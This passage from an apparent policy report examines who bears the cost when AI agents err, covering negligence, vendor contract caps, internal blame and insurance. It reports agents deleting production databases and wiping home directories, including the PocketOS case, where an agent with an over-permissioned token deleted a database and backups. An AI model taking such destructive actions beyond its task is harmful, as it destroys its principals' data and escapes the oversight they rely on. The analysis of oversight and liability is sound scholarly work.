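Whether it is careless to omit a safeguard depends partly on what the safeguard would have cost. Judge Learned Hand gave this idea its best-known form in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sunk, while its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L):

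B < P × L

In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), Judge Learned Hand decided that a barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during daytime working hours. He didn't decide whether barges also needed watching at night. The same question arises for AI agents, some of which do their longest runs at night.

Suppose an agent with no checks has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of destroying the shop's records and costing it $50,000. The expected harm is $50 a day. Few precautions remove the whole risk, so we should compare a precaution's burden with the harm it would prevent. The table uses the costs and catch rates from the earlier example about constant review, plus the assumption that well-explained prompts for the day's five production commands would catch half of the dangerous ones.

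| Precaution | Burden per day | Harm prevented per day | Careless to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves all 200 actions | $83 | $6.80 | No |
| A person approves five production commands | $4.60 | $25 | Yes |
| Automated review of every action | Close to zero | $44.50 | Yes |
| Read-only login | Low if the agent rarely changes data | $50 | Usually |

On these numbers, an employer would be careless to run the agent in bypass mode, but would not be careless to go without constant prompts. One precaution can also make another unnecessary. Automated review leaves $5.50 a day of expected harm, and the five prompts would prevent only $2.75 of that at a cost of $4.60. The employer would owe the shop those prompts only if the possible loss were more than about $83,000. The possible loss would be well above that if the agent could delete the records of a hundred such shops.

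The employer's calculation might be quite different, because it has no financial reason to count the shop's $50,000 unless it expects to pay that amount. Liability is supposed to make the two calculations match.

In practice, nobody knows the probability of harm this precisely, and judges and juries seldom do the arithmetic. They decide what a reasonable company would have done, usually with help from expert witnesses and industry guidance. The vendor's instructions would matter too, and a lawyer for the shop would ask why the employer had ignored Anthropic's warnings about bypass mode.

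The employer couldn't fully defend itself by saying many other companies use bypass mode. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners at fault for failing to provide working radios, which would have picked up a storm warning. Most of the industry didn't supply them either, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available safeguard.

### Blaming the software

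In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told Moffatt that Air Canada accepted applications for its reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after issuing a ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price flights. The airline then refused the refund because a page linked from the chatbot's answer ruled out applications after travel.

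Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

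The tribunal held that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page, so the chatbot's autonomy didn't help Air Canada. But the airline didn't say what kind of chatbot it was, so the tribunal had little chance to consider the question in depth. An employee represented the airline, and it didn't produce the contract terms it was relying on. A better-prepared company might do better, especially if it had clearly warned customers that nobody reviewed the chatbot's answers.

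California has since put a similar principle into statute. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), a 2025 bill that took effect on January 1, 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers vendors, companies that customize a vendor's agent, and employers that only use it.

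Autonomy can still matter indirectly. In its analysis of AB 316, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) warned that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers and deployers can't foresee, which makes it harder for courts to assign blame. AB 316 doesn't remove that difficulty, because defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. They may also argue that someone else was partly at fault, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The employer therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the agent deleted the records on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted the deletion. That argument is weak when hundreds of public reports already describe agents mishandling files, but it might succeed for a more unusual accident.

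The shop must also still prove its case under AB 316. The law removes a defense but doesn't require an employer to supervise its agents in any particular way.

English law puts more weight on supervision, in the view of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed panel of judges, lawyers and academics. Its July 2026 statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, covers unintended harm. The statement doesn't bind any court, but judges may well follow it. English courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statement on cryptoassets, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, by the law firm Burges Salmon.

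The Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that developers, deployers or both would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce as saying that much will depend on "the level of autonomy and the degree of supervision", including supervision that someone should have provided but didn't. An employer that chooses bypass mode gives the agent more autonomy and supervises it less.

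The statement is even firmer about professionals such as lawyers and doctors. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's outputs is likely to be negligent. This is a good reason for a law firm to check an agent's draft contract before sending it to a client. It is a weaker reason to approve every command the agent runs while drafting, because a lawyer can supervise the output without watching each step.

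The Taskforce also suggests that professionals may sometimes be negligent for failing to use AI, such as a radiologist who misses a cancer that an available system would have detected. The same reasoning could apply to permission prompts. If automated review becomes standard and clearly catches more dangerous commands than tired developers do, an employer that still relies on those developers could be negligent. Legal pressure might then reduce human approval instead of preserving it.

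### Whether the vendor or the user has to answer

A company that can't blame its software may still be able to blame another company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicant Derek Mobley is trying to hold the software vendor responsible. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software without success, and that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it supplied software and made no hiring decisions.

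In July 2024, a federal court in California let Mobley v. Workday continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. Judge Rita Lin relied on a distinction between software that only applies an employer's own criteria and software that takes part in deciding whom to reject. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software did the latter. In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

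If Mobley's theory succeeds, a vendor could become liable because employers have delegated more of the decision to its product. The employers could still be liable too, since anti-discrimination law also applies to them. A vendor that expected such claims would have a reason to keep a person involved in rejections, even if its customers wanted full automation.

In a case about AI shopping, a court treated the agent as the user's tool instead. The AI company Perplexity makes the Comet browser, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and its California counterpart. In March 2026, Amazon won a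 preliminary order blocking the assistant.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, canceled that order on August 4. It found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court reasoned that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

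The court did not consider Perplexity to be the one accessing Amazon, even though Perplexity's servers guided the assistant through the site. But it left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might be, and it didn't address liability in tort (the branch of law that includes negligence). Eric Goldman, the law professor who hosts the blog where McCarthy wrote, expects courts to look more closely at how much vendors help their agents. He thinks that at some undefined point the vendor will become the one legally responsible.

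If the user is the one who acted, an employee who sends an agent to a supplier's website could put the employer in breach of the supplier's terms, even if the agent does no other harm. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since turned to contract law. Amazon filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity on September 21. It also began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, with a message telling customers that an unauthorized agent violated conditions they had accepted.

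The UK Taskforce expects responsibility to vary along the supply chain. A company that makes a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for uses it couldn't foresee. The firms that build products on the model and the employers that use those products are more exposed. A&O Shearman describes them as a "squeezed middle", because they may be liable to the people they harm without being able to recover the money from the model's developer.

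Pinsent Masons oversimplifies the statement when it summarizes it as meaning that more autonomy makes a developer's liability more likely. The passage it quotes also covers deployers, and A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce thinks courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable when agents act with very high autonomy, unless tort law develops further.

A vendor can also reduce what it owes by showing that the harmed customer was partly at fault. The Taskforce's examples include a user who ignores warnings or fails to step in when errors first appear. If an employer sued its vendor over the deleted records, the vendor would probably point to its warnings about bypass mode and to the developer who was asleep. The employer would bear more of its own loss because it had chosen a looser setting, which gives employers a direct incentive to be cautious.

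### The EU's new product liability rules

From December 9, 2026, the EU will have the broadest product liability rules for software among the jurisdictions discussed here. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. An injured person has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness.

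A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Manufacturers remain responsible for software updates under their control and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service can count as the manufacturer. A business that rebuilds a vendor's agent could therefore take on the vendor's liability, though one that only changes the permission settings probably wouldn't.

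The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely. This could greatly help claimants when even the developer of an AI model can't fully explain its behavior. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability to an injured person by contract.

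But the directive compensates only damage suffered by individuals, so companies cannot claim for their own losses. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property, except property that its owner uses only for professional purposes. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data, but only if nobody uses the data for professional purposes.

The exclusion for data is stricter than the one for property. If a defective agent destroyed a freelance designer's laptop, which the designer also used at home, the designer could claim for the laptop and the family photos on it, but not for client files or a contact list that mixed friends with customers. No one can claim under the directive for financial loss, discrimination or a privacy violation alone.

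The directive therefore doesn't cover the central example. The employer can't use it to recover the cost of its deleted database, and neither can the online shop, because both are companies with business data. Most mistakes by coding agents and office agents would fall outside it for the same reason. Claimants may still be able to use national contract and negligence law, but without the directive's easier rules of proof. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make proof easier in fault-based claims, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

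The new rules will probably change vendors' behavior more than employers'. A company selling a household agent that can delete family photos has a stronger reason to make the agent ask before deleting anything. If the company uses the same defaults in its business product, employers and their customers could also benefit, even though the law doesn't cover them.

### How much caution liability produces

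The best argument that liability restrains agents is that it can work without a court case, because a company's lawyers can anticipate a lawsuit and insist on safer settings. Legal concerns were part of the reason Nuro wouldn't approve skipping permissions. Telling staff to be careful isn't enough to protect an employer, because vicarious liability makes it responsible when they aren't. If the employer is wealthy and has many customers, a single incident could lead to a very expensive set of claims.

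So far, those lawyers have little law to rely on. Among the leading cases, only *Moffatt* ended in a final award against a deployer, and it concerned a chatbot that gave bad advice rather than an agent that took a harmful action. The rulings in *Mobley* and the Amazon case came at early stages, and AB 316 is less than a year old. This uncertainty might lead a cautious general counsel to favor strict rules, but an ambitious chief executive could just as easily conclude that companies don't get sued over what their agents do.

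Small awards weaken the incentive further. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 customers the same bad advice, costing each of them $650, or $650,000 in total. If only one in 100 sues, the company pays $6,500 in damages, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the mistake. Group lawsuits can raise the damages to match the total harm, but only where the law and the customers' contracts allow them.

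Proving what caused the harm may be the hardest part. Courts normally ask whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce expects this test to remain workable in many AI disputes. Experts could rerun an agent with different inputs or safeguards to see whether it makes the same mistake. If a company failed to keep records that would have settled the question, an English court could draw conclusions against it, which gives employers a legal as well as a practical reason to keep good logs.

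A claim based on missing approval prompts is especially difficult because the shop has to show that a prompt would probably have prevented the deletion. The employer could argue that its developer would have clicked "approve", as most of Anthropic's testers did. The shop might answer that a clear prompt showing recent customer orders would have worked better, but it would need evidence. Its case would be much stronger if the employer had instead turned off automated review, which did far better than those testers.

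English courts have occasionally relaxed this test. In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), science could not establish which employer's asbestos had caused a worker's cancer, so the court accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. Courts haven't extended that approach beyond personal injury. Unless they do, employers will face less risk of liability for omitting a weak safeguard than for omitting a strong one. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent accidents, but it gives little reason to think courts will force employers to bring back routine prompts.

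A company that doesn't know what standard of care a court will expect may also collect evidence that it was careful instead of reducing the danger. Thousands of recorded approvals could look good in a trial, even if nobody had read the prompts. Vendors have a similar problem, as the Taskforce suggests that the maker of an application may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has previously issued updates to address risks. A&O Shearman notes that this could discourage updates, but expects the fear of being sued for not providing them to matter more.

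Liability does least to restrain companies that can't pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explained that people have too little reason to take care when they could cause more harm than they can afford to compensate. For example, a small contractor with $30,000 in assets might run an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $2 million of damage. The expected harm is $2,000, but the contractor's expected payment is only $30. The contractor may still be careful to protect its reputation, but the threat of a lawsuit gives it very little additional reason to be. Companies that can't pay are often the same small firms that have no administrator and can't negotiate with their vendors.

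### Proposals for new rules

Some scholars would keep most of the existing law. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defends negligence, with qualifications, as a way to govern companies that develop and release general-purpose models. He argues that while other regulation remains weak, tort law will play a large part in controlling serious risks of physical injury. Courts can adapt negligence as the technology changes, but they would need years to develop clear standards for something as specific as a permission setting.

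In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. Under their proposal, if a company replaced its night-shift clerk with an AI agent, a court would compare the agent's conduct with what the law expects of a person doing the same job, instead of looking only for a careless manager or developer.

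*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Anat Lior, 2020) goes further and proposes extending vicarious liability to AI by analogy. The employer would then pay for the deleted records even if everyone had behaved sensibly. Under negligence, an employer that has installed automated review might owe nothing for the remaining $5.50 a day of expected harm. Under vicarious liability, it would have to pay for that harm too, which would give it a reason to run the agent less often or give it less access, without waiting for a court to decide which precautions were reasonable. But careful employers would also have to pay, which could discourage them from using agents that are safer than the people they replace.

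That concern leads Ryan Abbott, one of the experts the UK Taskforce consulted, to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), he proposes that when an automated system is safer than a person, its supplier should face negligence claims instead of strict liability. Reducing suppliers' liability in this way would encourage safer automation. Applied to agents, his idea would favor automated review over human approval wherever the evidence showed that automated review worked better.

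Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) focuses on developers and much larger disasters. It proposes strict liability for some harms from advanced AI, and extra damages when an accident narrowly missed becoming a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate. Developers would then have to take these risks into account before a catastrophe, because afterwards there might be nobody left to sue. The approach would do little about an ordinary accident such as a deleted database, which comes nowhere near a catastrophe.

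Lawmakers would have to decide which agents and companies any new rules cover. A policy brief from interface, a European think tank, suggests classifying agents by their autonomy as a first step toward liability rules. Lawmakers could then set stricter rules for an agent that runs overnight than for one that stops for approval at every step. But the same product can work either way, so its category would have to depend on the customer's settings as well as the vendor's design.

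The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model product liability bill for frontier AI. It defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses, operates, integrates or makes available a frontier model, even for their own use. That clearly includes employers and, read literally, also an employee who opens Claude Code, so a legislature that adopted this wording would need to be careful about which duties it imposed on deployers.

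In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law treat agents as having legal duties without giving them rights, and that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions. Such refusals could prevent some harm, even at a firm with no money. They wouldn't have saved the customer records, though, because the agent had mistaken them for old test data.

An old solution for firms that can't pay damages is to set money aside in advance. Roman law allowed a slave to do business with a fund called a *peculium*. The master was liable in full for transactions he had ordered, but otherwise often only up to the value of the fund. Ugo Pagallo has proposed a digital version for robots and software agents. A contractor might have to deposit $200,000 before giving an agent access to a client's live data, and more if the agent could act without approval. Victims would at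 least know that some money was available. But the contractor in the earlier example has only $30,000, so it would have to find an insurer or accept an agent with less access.

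## Contracts: how the loss is divided between vendor, customer and employee

Vendors write their contracts to avoid paying for an agent's mistakes, including those a contractor can't afford. Under the standard terms of three large vendors, the business customer bears nearly all of a large loss. This supports the counterweight claim, because the customer can also lock the agent's settings. But the employee who loosens those settings rarely pays any of the loss, and the vendor that chose the default settings pays very little.

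### What vendors promise to pay

Vendors promise little. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic supplies Claude and its output "as is", a disclaimer that removes promises the law might otherwise read into a sale. OpenAI, in the May 2025 version of its business agreement, and Salesforce, in its *Main Services Agreement* (2026), do promise that the service will broadly match its documentation. If Salesforce breaks that promise, though, the customer can only end the contract and get back prepaid fees for the unused months.

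Even if a customer proves that its vendor was at fault, all three vendors' contracts cap liability at about a year's fees. They also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, such as sales a company misses while its systems are down.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually from a lawsuit by an outsider. These vendors' indemnities cover intellectual property claims, such as an allegation that the product copies someone else's code. They don't cover a customer's losses when its AI agent destroys records.

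| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months for the service at fault |
| When the vendor may owe more than the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, willful misconduct | No exception |
| Losses the vendor excludes | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data | Indirect losses, including lost profits, with some exceptions | Indirect losses, lost profits, business interruption |
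| Outsiders' claims the vendor covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |

ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded the same exceptions to OpenAI's cap. These exceptions could matter in an extreme case, but gross negligence is much worse than ordinary carelessness, so the customer might need to show, for example, that OpenAI knew about a serious fault and ignored it. Anthropic and OpenAI also send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so other customers may never learn how such a claim ended.

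Customers who use beta services have even less protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap the company's liability for these services at $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is lower, and don't require it to provide any indemnity.

### A $2 million loss under a $120,000 cap

Suppose a company pays its vendor $10,000 a month, and its agent deletes the customer records. The company spends $500,000 rebuilding them, loses $1.1 million in sales and pays $400,000 to customers, for a total of $2 million. A cap of twelve months' fees limits the vendor's share to $120,000:

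$2,000,000 − $120,000 = $1,880,000

The customer therefore bears at least 94% of the loss, and probably more. It can recover the $120,000 only if it proves that the vendor was legally at fault and that the contract doesn't exclude too much of the loss. The lost sales are almost certainly excluded. Anthropic's exclusion also lists lost data, although a lawyer could argue that the cost of rebuilding records is a direct loss. If that argument failed, the customer might bear the entire $2 million.

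The copyright indemnity doesn't cover the deletion, even if it has no cap, because nobody is accusing the company of copying anything. The company could be fully protected against a $2 million copyright claim but have almost no protection against a deletion that causes a $2 million loss.

Indemnities can also make the customer pay more. If an online shop that lost its order history sued Anthropic instead of the employer, Anthropic could argue that the employer had to defend Anthropic. Anthropic's terms make customers cover outsiders' claims related to data the customers provided, and the liability cap doesn't apply to that obligation.

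A large customer might negotiate a higher cap, but even tripling it would leave the company with $1.64 million of the loss. The cap would have to equal almost 17 years' fees to cover all of it. A small firm that spends $12,000 a year has a tenth of the original protection, though its agent could delete an equally valuable database.

There is a reasonable case for leaving most of the loss with the customer. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. The customer knows which environment it has connected the agent to, and it controls the agent's login. If vendors paid for every deletion, they would have to charge careful customers more to cover the losses of careless ones.

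But only the vendor can retrain a reviewing model that misses dangerous commands, and in this example it pays at most 6% of the loss when the model fails. The vendor still has a reason to improve the model, because customers may leave after a bad accident, but the contract adds little incentive.

### Whether the contract requires human review

For ordinary office and coding work, vendors mostly leave the decision about human review to the customer. Anthropic makes customers responsible for judging whether outputs suit their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". Its liability cap is the same in every permission mode, so a company that required approval for every command would have the same $120,000 limit as one that used bypass mode.

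According to OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers decide how much access and authority to give its agents and are responsible for what the agents do. They must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions. Customers don't have to approve each action in advance, but an employer would struggle to argue that leaving an agent unattended with permission to delete live records met this standard. Under the business agreement, customers must also cover outsiders' claims against OpenAI that arise from the customer breaking its terms. Poor oversight could therefore add to what the employer owes.

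Vendors are much stricter about decisions that affect individuals. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review high-risk recommendations about matters such as credit, jobs and insurance before anyone acts on them. The reviewer must have authority to change the recommendation. A company that let an agent reject job applicants without this review would break the policy and would have to cover any resulting claims against Anthropic, with no cap on the amount. This liability gives companies a strong contractual reason to keep a person involved.

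Anthropic has widened this requirement. A 2025 update applied it only to outputs that consumers would see, but the current policy also covers an employer's evaluation of its own staff. The policy exempts business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual, so cleaning up a database normally needs no human review. It also exempts some decisions entirely in the person's favor, such as paying an insurance claim.

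Salesforce's AI policy (2025) has a similar rule. A person must make any decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, and must consider more than the AI's recommendation. Breaking this rule is a material breach, so Salesforce can end the contract if the customer doesn't fix the problem within 30 days.

Salesforce (2026) relies on restricting access for outside agents that connect to its systems. Each agent must use its own credentials and take only the data it needs, but the rules include no approval step. If a connected outside product deletes a customer's data, Salesforce accepts no responsibility, even if it has labeled the product "certified".

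Vendors can use copyright indemnities to reward customers for keeping safeguards on. OpenAI withdraws its indemnity for outputs if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. According to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, Microsoft likewise requires customers who can configure certain AI products to follow its published safeguards to get its copyright protection. SAMexpert also reports that in June 2026 Microsoft removed that protection's label from Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, without announcing the change.

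A vendor could use the same method for deletions, for example by offering a $1 million cap to customers who keep automated review on and require approval for production changes. In the earlier example, that would save a careful customer up to $880,000. None of the three vendors offers this in its standard terms.

### Losses that need no lawsuit

Of the $2 million in the example, the company loses $1.6 million without anyone suing it, as a first-party loss, which is damage that an agent does to its own deployer. If only one customer in ten asks for compensation, the company's payments to customers fall from $400,000 to $40,000, but it must still rebuild the records and absorb the lost sales.

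That may make first-party loss the most direct incentive a deployer has. The company bears the loss immediately, without anyone having to prove carelessness or a court having to decide who owes the money. The danger is also familiar. Xu and colleagues cite cases from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents deleted production databases and wiped home directories. Even the contractor with $30,000 in assets, which has little to fear from a $2 million lawsuit, would suffer if an agent destroyed the contractor's accounts and unfinished work.

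How much this matters depends on the company's size. A $1.88 million loss is about 0.4% of annual revenue at a company with $500 million in sales, and about 38% at one with $5 million. The smaller company has more reason to worry but is less likely to have an administrator who can reduce the risk.

A company that bears its own losses also has reason to choose the cheapest protection, which may not be closer supervision. If a tested backup that its agents can't reach would cut the loss from a deletion from $1.6 million to $50,000, the company can sensibly give its agents more freedom. But a backup can't recall an email or make leaked records private again. Those mistakes may cost the company little directly but harm its customers a lot, so the company needs some other reason to prevent them.

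### Who pays inside the company

Employers seldom recover the cost of an accident from the employee who chose the agent's settings. Few employees could pay $1.88 million, and California law largely prevents employers from making them pay for losses caused by ordinary carelessness.

A hypothetical example shows how the incentives differ. Switching from automated review to bypass mode saves a developer 15 minutes a day, worth $25 to the employer. It also adds a 1 in 50,000 chance each day of the $2 million accident. If the accident happens, the employer loses $1.88 million and fires the developer, who loses $50,000 in income before finding another job.

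| | Gain per day | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | $25 of work | $37.60 |
| Developer | 15 minutes | $1 |

The employer should forbid bypass mode here, but the developer has good reason to use it. The developer pays $1 to save 15 minutes, which are worth $25 at $100 an hour. This assumes that the developer benefits from the time saved, perhaps by going home earlier or finishing more work before a performance review.

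Experience won't necessarily change the developer's mind. At 250 working days a year, one developer would have the accident about once every 200 years, so they could use bypass mode for a whole career and probably never see it. An employer with 100 such developers would see one about every two years. The employer therefore has better evidence of the danger and more to lose, which is a good argument for letting it set the limits.

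The employer is also made up of people with their own incentives. If a team's manager gets credit for faster work while a central budget pays for accidents, the manager may want bypass mode as much as the developers do. A company could charge part of the cost of each accident to the team that caused it, but a team with a $300,000 budget can't absorb a $1.88 million loss.

### Blame for the person who clicked

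Employers can give staff a larger stake by recording who approved each action. Xu and colleagues say organizations keep human signoff so that someone remains accountable when an agent makes a costly mistake. This is plausible, though they offer no measurements to support it. It is less clear whether accountability makes the person more careful or just gives the company someone to blame.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the second possibility in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that people who operate automated systems can absorb blame in a similar way, protecting the system's reputation even when they had little control over what it did.

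One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators made mistakes, but blaming them alone would have left the misleading light in place.

A forced approval can put a developer in the same position. The prompt displays `make clean && make`, the developer clicks "approve", and the command destroys the source code. The log records the developer's name and the time of the click, but it may not show that the employer required 200 approvals that day, or that the prompt left out what the command would delete. If the company disciplines the developer and changes nothing else, the next developer will face the same prompt. The employer would normally still have to compensate customers,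 but blaming the developer could protect the reputations of the managers who designed the process.

Some evidence suggests that people assign blame this way. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made an error, participants put more blame on that one, whether human or machine. When both did, participants blamed the machine less. The study didn't test how employers treat staff, and its findings about fatal crashes may not apply to losses such as a deleted database.

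The 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona shows why such cases are hard to judge. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that the driver had been distracted by a phone but also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. Holding the driver responsible was reasonable, but it didn't address Uber's part in the accident.

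The reply to Elish is that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from trusting the aid too much. But in an earlier study of professional pilots, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), imposing accountability made no clear difference, although pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

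Both studies are old, and neither involved approving hundreds of commands a day. The survey by Wu and colleagues also gives some reason to doubt that accountability leads to closer review, since developers of safety-critical systems, who presumably have more to answer for, reported approving more without close review. Accountability probably helps most when a person has the time and information to make a good decision and can refuse without being blamed for delays. Those conditions could hold for a developer approving five production commands a day, but hardly for one approving 200 routine commands.

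The employer could also hold someone responsible for the decision that made the accident possible, such as an administrator's decision to let an agent delete live records. The administrator makes that decision once and can spend an hour on it, while the developer may have had only a few seconds to consider the deletion.

Blame can also discourage people from reporting mistakes that did no harm. US aviation partly solves this by often waiving the penalty for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An employer could similarly protect a developer who admits to approving a dangerous command in a test environment, and then remove the agent's access before the same thing happens to live data.

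## What insurance covers and excludes when an agent errs

A company that has to bear $1.88 million of a $2 million loss will probably turn to its insurer. Business policies generally pay only after certain events, such as a break-in or a customer's claim, and an agent that uses a valid login to delete a database may cause neither. Insurers are also adding AI exclusions to some policies while promising AI cover in others, so two companies with the same accident could recover very different amounts.

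### What makes each policy pay

Cyber insurance comes closest to covering a deleted database. It commonly covers the cost of investigating an incident, restoring systems and handling legal claims, as well as income lost during an outage. Lost income is usually the largest part of a claim, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report. But the insurer pays only if the incident fits the policy's defined terms. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) lists "security failure", "unauthorized access" and "network interruption" among the common terms and warns that their wording varies widely.

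Technology errors-and-omissions insurance (tech E&O) covers a technology company when customers claim that its mistake cost them money. Professional liability insurance provides similar cover for lawyers, accountants and other advisers. Neither normally covers the policyholder's own cost of fixing the mistake. Insurers often sell tech E&O and cyber cover together, but each part has its own conditions for payment.

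Commercial general liability insurance (CGL) covers injuries to other people, damage to their property, and a few other harms such as defamation. Directors' and officers' insurance (D&O) covers claims that a company's leaders did something wrong. The insurance trade group PLUS (2026) points out that nobody expects D&O to replace cyber, tech E&O or general liability cover, and that insurers add exclusions to make this clear. A typical D&O policy defines a "wrongful act" as almost any act, error or omission, which might otherwise seem to include poor supervision of an agent.

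### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) adds that the agent used an access token with too many permissions, and that the newest surviving copy of the data was three months old. PocketOS later recovered its data.

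For insurance, the most important fact is that there was no attacker. The table applies typical policy wording to this kind of accident and doesn't describe the insurance PocketOS actually had.

| Policy | What usually makes it pay | Cover for a similar accident | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: security failure | Unauthorized access or an attack | Doubtful | Whether the agent had permission to use the token |
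| Cyber: system failure | An accidental outage | Likely, if the company bought this option | A waiting period or a low limit for AI losses |
| Tech E&O | A customer's claim over a mistake | Likely for customers' claims, absent for the company's own costs | An AI exclusion |
| General liability | Injury, physical damage, defamation and similar harms | Almost certainly absent | Physical damage or injury |
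| D&O | A claim against the company's leaders | Absent for the deletion, possible for a later investor lawsuit | An AI exclusion |

The system-failure option is probably a company's best chance of coverage when its own agent causes an outage. Many cyber insurers sell it to cover accidental interruptions as well as attacks, but it often has a waiting period. A 12-hour waiting period, for example, would exclude losses from the first 12 hours of PocketOS's 30-hour outage.

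Without that option, the company would have to argue that the agent's access was unauthorized. It could say that nobody had given the agent the token for that task. The insurer would reply that the token was valid and that the company had left it where its agent could use it. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Amazon case concerned a different law, but it might help the insurer. If an agent is only a tool, the access was by the developer, who was authorized to use the database.

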